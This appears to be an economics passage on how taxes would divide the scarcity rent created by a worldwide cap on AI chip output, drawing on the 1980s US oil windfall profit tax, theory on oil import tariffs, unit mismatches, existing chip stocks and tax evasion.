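In theory, profit taxes follow the rent most closely because they allow for both price and cost. But at a rate of 62.5 percent, a company bears only 37.5 cents of each extra dollar it spends, so it has less reason to control costs and more reason to label other expenses as chip costs. A company that operates in several countries can also report its profit where the rate is lowest. The tax would also discourage research unless companies could deduct their spending on it.

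Australia began taxing resource rent on new offshore oil projects in July 1984. In their *Editors' Introduction* to a special issue on energy taxes, Erickson and Frank (1985) concluded from an article on the Australian plan that efficient energy taxes are easier in theory than in practice because rents are hard to identify.

Taxes that vary with price or profit have another advantage if companies dislike risk, because the government shares the risk by taking less in bad years and more in good ones. In Grafton's model, such charges generally increase the expected rent from a fishery when fish prices vary and a quota has a positive price.

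### The windfall profit tax on American oil

The best-known tax on the price above a base is the US tax on domestic crude oil, which ran from 1980 to 1988. The federal government had controlled oil prices since 1971. As it let them rise to world levels, Congress passed the tax to recover much of the oil companies' gain. The Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s* (2006) stresses that, despite its name, this was an excise tax. Producers owed a percentage of the gap between the selling price and a base price that rose with inflation.

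| Type of oil | Rate for major companies | Rate for independents | Average base price, 1980 | Average base price, spring 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most oil from reservoirs in production before 1979 | 70 percent | 50 percent | $12.81 | $19.54 |
| Oil from very low-output wells and the Naval Petroleum Reserve | 60 percent | 30 percent | $15.20 | $23.19 |
| Newly discovered oil, heavy oil and some oil that is hard to extract | 30 percent, later 22.5 percent for new oil | same | $16.55 | $22.92 |

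Congress taxed old oil most heavily because companies had decided to produce it when they expected much lower prices. It set lower rates where it thought high prices would lead companies to produce more. A chip tax could similarly set a higher rate on existing chip models than on new ones.

At the average world price of $32.37 in 1980, a major company owed about $13.70 on a barrel of old oil, before an adjustment for state taxes. The base prices were not closely tied to production costs, so the tax could have exceeded the profit on a barrel that was expensive to produce. A barrel that cost $25 to produce, for example, would have earned a profit of only $7.37. Congress therefore limited the tax to 90 percent of the net income from each barrel, or $6.63 here. The limit kept the tax below the profit, but applying it required working out costs as well as prices.

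Oil producers could not pass the tax on because refiners could buy untaxed imports at the world price. As with chips under a binding cap, the tax did not change the price buyers paid. But it reduced oil output, because no quota determined how much was produced and some wells were not worth pumping as hard at the lower after-tax price.

The Congressional Research Service estimated that the tax reduced domestic oil production by between 1.2 and 4.8 percent from 1980 to 1986. The range is wide because the service assumed supply elasticities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. *Taxes and US Oil Production* (Rao 2018) later estimated the elasticity from records of individual California wells. Because the tax treated similar wells differently, Rao could compare their output in the same month, when their owners presumably had similar expectations about future prices. An earlier draft of the paper used 30 million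 monthly observations from more than 140,000 wells.

The published estimates range from about 0.30 to 0.37. If the rest of the country responded as California did, the tax reduced output by roughly 2 percent. Most of the reduction came from wells that pumped more slowly, and few wells closed because of the tax.

Producers also knew that the tax was temporary, so they had a reason to leave oil in the ground until it ended. Rao therefore considers the estimates an upper bound on the response to a permanent tax. Chip makers would have the same incentive if they could save quota rights. Suppose the cap is 4 million chips a year, and a tax of $25,000 applies this year but not next. Ignoring interest, companies would save 2.5 million rights for next year. The price would be $62,500 this year and $37,500 next year, even though the tax is less than the rent. If unused rights expired at the end of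 each year, the price would stay at $50,000 in both years.

The government expected the oil tax to raise $393 billion by 1990, but it raised only $80 billion. Producers could deduct the tax from their taxable income, so the treasury's net gain was about $38 billion. Annual receipts peaked at $22 billion in fiscal 1982 and had fallen to $15 million by 1987. The forecasters had assumed that oil prices would keep climbing, but prices fell from about $30 a barrel in the fall of 1985 to just over $10 the next summer, well below the inflation-adjusted base prices.

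That drop in revenue was bad for the budget, but it shows that the design worked as a tax on windfalls, because the tax disappeared when the windfall did. A fixed tax of $13.70 a barrel, the 1980 amount on old oil, would have been more than the entire price of some oil in 1986. A treasury or an international agency that applied a windfall tax to chips could not count on steady income.

The tax still required paperwork when it raised almost no revenue. About a million people and organizations counted as oil producers, and hundreds could own shares in a single property. Companies used three different methods to calculate the selling price of some Alaskan oil before the tax authorities settled the matter. Congress repealed the tax in August 1988, partly because it required so much effort and raised almost nothing, and partly because it discouraged domestic production and so increased imports.

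A chip tax would involve far fewer companies, but its base price would be harder to set. A barrel of oil in 1988 was much like one in 1979, so officials could adjust the old base for inflation. A new chip may cost twice as much to make as the model it replaces and do several times the work. Officials would need a new base for each generation, and they would get much of their cost information from the companies that owed the tax.

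## Taxes that reach only part of the capped output

A single country can tax only the chips that companies buy or make on its territory. A worldwide cap of 4 million chips fixes world supply but not the supply to any one country. Sellers send a country more chips when its buyers pay more and fewer when they pay less, so those buyers bear part of a national tax.

### One country taxes its purchases

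If the buyers in the example are split into two equal countries, each country buys 2 million chips at a price of $50,000, and 100,000 fewer for every $1,000 increase in price. One country then taxes its purchases at $10,000 a chip.

If sellers added the whole tax to the price, buyers in the taxing country would want only 1 million chips. The other million would have to go to the untaxed country, where buyers would take more only at a lower price. Sellers therefore move chips until they receive the same amount after tax in both countries, $45,000 per chip. Buyers then pay $55,000 in the taxing country and $45,000 in the other.

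| | Price in country A | Price in country B | Chips bought, A and B | Sellers receive after tax | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $50,000 | $50,000 | 2 million, 2 million | $50,000 | none |
| A taxes purchases at $10,000 | $55,000 | $45,000 | 1.5 million, 2.5 million | $45,000 | $15 billion |
| Tax of $10,000 at every factory | $50,000 | $50,000 | 2 million, 2 million | $40,000 | $40 billion |

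Sellers lose $5,000 on every chip, including those they sell where there is no tax, for a total of $20 billion, which is more than the tax raises. Buyers in the taxing country lose $8.75 billion of consumer surplus, but its treasury gains $15 billion, so the country has a net gain of $6.25 billion. Buyers in the other country gain $11.25 billion, though their government does nothing. The world loses $2.5 billion because the tax shifts half a million chips to buyers who value them less.

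The taxing country comes out ahead only if the sellers' shareholders live elsewhere. If they all lived in the taxing country, it would lose $13.75 billion. This is a problem for the United States, where Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are based.

The elasticity formula gives the general rule. Let a be the taxing country's share of world demand and D the demand elasticity, the same everywhere. With world output fixed, one country can get more chips only if the others give them up, so the elasticity of supply to that country is D × (1 − a)/a. Putting this into S/(S + D) gives

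pass-through = 1 − a

Buyers in a country with half of world demand therefore pay half of that country's tax, and buyers in a country with a tenth of demand pay 90 percent. For the same reason, drivers pay most of a state fuel tax, and Britain's carbon charge could lower the European permit price only slightly.

Sellers can avoid part of a tax in one country only if they can redirect chips to other countries. According to a VoxEU column on a possible European tariff on Russian energy, the tariff would cause the largest drop in the price Russia accepts when Russian supply is inelastic. Chips are easy to ship, but a treaty could require sellers to send exactly 2 million to each country. A tax of $10,000 in one country would then come entirely out of sellers' rent.

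Buyers may also be able to put their data centers across the border. If this cost cloud companies in the taxing country an extra $4,000 a chip, they would all do it. They would pay $48,000 for each chip, or $52,000 including the extra cost, and the treasury would collect nothing.

The American tariff on chips such as Nvidia's H200 is an extreme case of partial coverage, because it exempts imports for American data centers. Computer processing units worth $143.2 billion entered the country almost untaxed in the first half of 2026, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026).

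*What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government review that could end the exemption was due on July 1 but had not appeared by late August. Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t* reported that a separate set of tariffs proposed in November also exempts chips and servers. If the United States taxed data center chips under a worldwide cap, and American buyers made up 60 percent of demand, those buyers would bear about 40 percent of the tax.

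### How much oil importers can gain

Economists worked out most of this theory for oil. In *On Capturing Oil Rents with a National Excise Tax* (1982), Bergstrom argued that suppliers would bear a permanent tax on all the world's oil. He also calculated the best tax for a single country from its imports as a share of world output and its demand elasticity.

Bergstrom's tax is a constant percentage of the price, which matters because oil owners can choose when to sell. Suppose oil costs nothing to extract and sells for $100 a barrel now and $105 next year, while the interest rate is 5 percent. A 20 percent tax leaves the owner $80 now or $84 next year, so waiting still earns 5 percent. An excise tax of $20 a barrel leaves $80 or $85, so waiting earns 6.25 percent and owners prefer to wait. As Amundsen and Bergman (2005) explain in *International Redistribution of Resource Rents*, an excise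 tax therefore raises the oil price now and lowers it later. Chip makers can't delay sales like this if unused quota rights expire each year.

A national tax can benefit a large importer because buying less lowers the price of everything it still buys. Against that, some of its buyers go without oil they value above what the seller would accept. Newbery (2005), in *Why Tax Energy?*, gives the tax that balances the two when producers have already decided how much to supply and demand is equally elastic everywhere:

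tax / sellers' price = share / (1 − share) × 1 / demand elasticity

At an elasticity of 1, a country with 15 percent of world imports should set a tax of about 18 percent. The chip example has straight-line demand, for which Newbery's rule is

tax = share × (highest price any buyer would pay − sellers' price)

For a country with half the demand, the best tax is about $13,300 a chip. The country gains $6.7 billion from it, only slightly more than from a tax of $10,000.

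If both countries follow the rule, each sets a tax of $20,000. Neither then draws chips away from the other, so buyers in both pay $50,000, and the two governments collect half of the sellers' rent. With three equal countries acting separately, each would set a tax of $10,000, and with eleven, each would set a tax of $2,000. If the countries agreed on a common tax, they could collect the full $40,000 of rent.

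Bergstrom concluded that American oil taxes were far below the best level. Newbery's later estimates put the best import tax above or below the actual tax, depending on the shape of the demand curve. The United States taxed oil at about $10 a barrel in 2001. The best import tax was about $16.60 if demand was a straight line, but only $4.60 if demand had a constant elasticity of 1. If producers can change their output after seeing the tax, the best tax might be only half as high.

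The economist Santiago Rubio finds further limits in two papers. *On Capturing Oil Rents with a National Excise Tax Revisited* (Rubio 2004) shows that, with competitive sellers, a constant tariff is best if extraction costs nothing, but the tariff must eventually fall if extraction gets more expensive as the oil runs out.

The later paper, Rubio Jorge's *On Capturing Rent from a Non-Renewable Resource International Monopoly* (2007), studies a monopolist that sets the price. It finds that importing countries can capture part of the monopolist's rent, but less than Bergstrom's suggestion of nearly all of it. In a numerical example, the best initial tariff is almost 85 percent lower with two importing countries than with one. That figure doesn't carry over to chips, because the tariff in this model benefits importers by slowing extraction, which keeps later costs down, and slower chip production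 has no such effect. In both cases, though, buyers are weaker when they are divided.

Oil supply is also not truly fixed. *Optimum Commodity Taxation with a Non-Renewable Resource* points out that a tax changes the amount of oil that companies develop. Under a legal cap, chip supply stays fixed as long as producers still find it worthwhile to fill the quota.

*Environmental taxes on exhaustible resources* (Amundsen and Schöb, 1999) concludes that oil owners bore most of Europe's gasoline taxes, because from the mid-1980s taxes rose, pretax prices fell, and pump prices stayed roughly the same. But the world oil price collapsed in 1986 for reasons that had little to do with European taxes, so pretax prices would have fallen anyway.

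### Taxing chips at the factory

A tax collected at every factory reaches all output. Sellers can't avoid it by selling in another country, so a $10,000 tax costs them the full $10,000 and buyers everywhere pay $50,000. The drawback for the buying countries is that, unless a treaty shares the revenue, it goes to the country with the factories, which for advanced chips is mostly Taiwan.

A tax that misses some factories harms buyers less than one that misses some countries' purchases. Suppose producers in a country with a tax of $10,000 a chip hold half the quota rights, and producers in an untaxed country hold the rest. The taxed producers still earn $30,000 a chip, so they use all their rights, and the price stays at $50,000. If they can sell their rights abroad, where a chip earns $40,000, production will move to the untaxed country until its factories are full. The taxing country then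 loses revenue, but buyers still pay the same price.

### When the cap and the tax count different things

Suppose the cap limits total computing power instead of the number of chips. One unit is the power of one basic chip, and the cap is 4 million units. Buyers care only about computing power and pay $50,000 a unit. If the government charges $25,000 per chip, the tax on a chip twice as powerful as the basic one is only $12,500 per unit.

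Producers would switch to the more powerful chip even if it cost $40,000 to make, twice as much per unit of computing power as the basic one. It would sell for $100,000 and leave $35,000 after cost and tax, or $17,500 a unit, compared with $15,000 for a basic chip. Total computing power and its price would stay the same. But the treasury would collect $50 billion instead of $100 billion, and producers would keep only $10 billion of the difference. The other $40 billion would be wasted on higher production costs. A designer might get the same tax cut by putting two processors in one package and calling it one chip.

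The opposite mismatch, a cap on chips with a tax on computing power, can raise the price buyers pay. Suppose the cap is 4 million chips, and basic chips cost $10,000 to make while double-power chips cost $30,000. Without a tax, producers make only double-power chips, because each earns them $30,000 and a basic chip would earn only $20,000. Buyers get 8 million units of computing power at $30,000 each. With a tax of $15,000 per unit, producers make 1 million basic chips and 3 million double-power chips. Buyers then get 7 million units at $35,000 each. The cap still binds, and producers still earn $10,000 a chip. A tax of $25,000 per chip would change neither the mix of chips nor the price.

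To stay neutral, the tax has to use the same unit as the cap. It should be a fixed amount per chip if each quota right permits one chip, or per unit of computing power if each right permits a certain amount of computing power. The tax then lowers the value of a right by the same amount whatever the producer uses it for.

Ordinary excise taxes raise a similar problem. Nesbit (2018), in *Excise Taxation and Product Quality Substitution*, reviews the theory that a per-unit tax leads people to buy fewer but better units. A $10 tax raises the price of a $10 bottle of wine to $20 and that of a $40 bottle to $50, so the better wine costs 2.5 times as much instead of 4 times. An ad valorem tax would leave the ratio at 4. Yoram Barzel, in a 1976 version of the theory, explained the effect as a shift from the taxed attributes of a good, here the number of bottles, to untaxed ones such as quality.

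Evidence is mixed on whether cigarette taxes shift smokers toward premium brands. Nesbit cites a study of cigarettes from 1990 to 1994 in which each 3-cent tax increase raised the market share of premium brands by one percentage point. A later study of 812 supermarkets found no such shift, though smokers bought more single packs and fewer cartons. Nicotine is the closest parallel to computing power. Evans and Farrelly found that adult smokers responded to higher taxes by smoking fewer but stronger cigarettes, which left their nicotine intake unchanged.

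In those markets the tax raises the price buyers pay, which gives them a reason to switch. Under a cap on the number of chips, the scarcity rent has already made better chips relatively cheaper, and a tax per chip only replaces part of that rent, so buyers have no new reason to switch. When the tax and the cap are measured in different units, producers switch instead, even if the price of computing power doesn't change.

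Measuring computing power is feasible but imperfect. An American export rule from November 2026 already sets a limit in "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's specifications, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit of 12 million equals the power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or roughly 16,000 per chip. A tax of $25,000 on an H100 would therefore be about $1.56 per unit of performance. The tax on an H200 would be the same, even though it has much more memory. If both the cap and the tax used this measure, designers would have a reason to improve whatever it leaves out.

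### Chips made before the tax

A cap makes existing chips more valuable, and a tax on new chips doesn't apply to them. Suppose companies bought 1 million spare chips at $10,000 each before the cap and sell them in its first year. Buyers then have 5 million chips available, and the price is $45,000. The owner of an old chip makes $35,000 and owes no tax. The maker of a new chip also sells it for $35,000 above cost, but keeps only $10,000 of that after a $25,000 tax.

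A larger stock of old chips can reduce the rent below the tax. With 5 million old chips for sale, the price before tax would be $25,000, and new chips would earn a rent of $15,000. A tax of $25,000 would then cut new production to 2 million chips and raise the price to $35,000. Owners of old chips, who don't pay the tax, would gain another $10,000 per chip. A government might therefore start with a low tax and raise it as the old chips sell or wear out.

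Most existing chips are not for sale, but their owners, mainly the largest cloud companies, would still benefit because new competitors would have to pay more under the output cap than the owners paid for the same equipment.

A one-time tax on existing chips could recover some of this gain. The owners would bear it, since the tax can't reduce the number of existing chips unless owners scrap them. But chips are hard to find once they have left the factory, and they may have changed hands several times. The November export rule covers some of them. According to The National Law Review, a foreign data center may need a new American license for chips it already has if it starts using them to serve Chinese companies. But the rule depends heavily on the data centers' own records of their customers.

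### Hiding chips from the tax collector

Without a tax, a chip earns its maker a $40,000 profit whether or not the maker declares it. A $25,000 tax cuts the profit on a declared chip to $15,000 but leaves the profit on an undeclared chip at $40,000.

If rights are tradable, the gain from hiding one more chip stays at $40,000, because the price of a right falls as the tax rises. Without trading, the tax gives a company that stays within its quota a reason to hide chips that it didn't have before, since it saves $25,000 on each chip it doesn't report.

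The tax also weakens the threat of taking away a cheater's quota. Consider a company with free rights to make 1 million chips a year that secretly makes another 100,000 and earns $4 billion on them. If inspectors catch it, it loses its rights for a year. Without the tax, those rights are worth $40 billion, so cheating pays only if the chance of getting caught is below 10 percent. With the tax, they are worth $15 billion, so cheating pays if the chance is below about 27 percent. An additional fine of $25 billion would restore the original deterrent.

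If producers secretly added 400,000 chips to the 4 million they declared, the price would fall to $48,000. Buyers would gain, but the cap would have failed, and honest producers would earn $2,000 less on every chip.

Evasion also depends on where in the supply chain the government collects the tax. *Do the Laws of Tax Incidence Hold?*, by Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues, examines American states that began collecting diesel taxes from distributors or large suppliers instead of filling stations. Revenue rose, and so did the share of the tax passed on in retail prices, probably because companies higher in the chain evaded less. In a capped chip market, better collection from producers who stay within their quotas would reduce their rent without raising the price. The factory is the obvious place to collect the tax, since inspectors would already be there to count chips for the cap.
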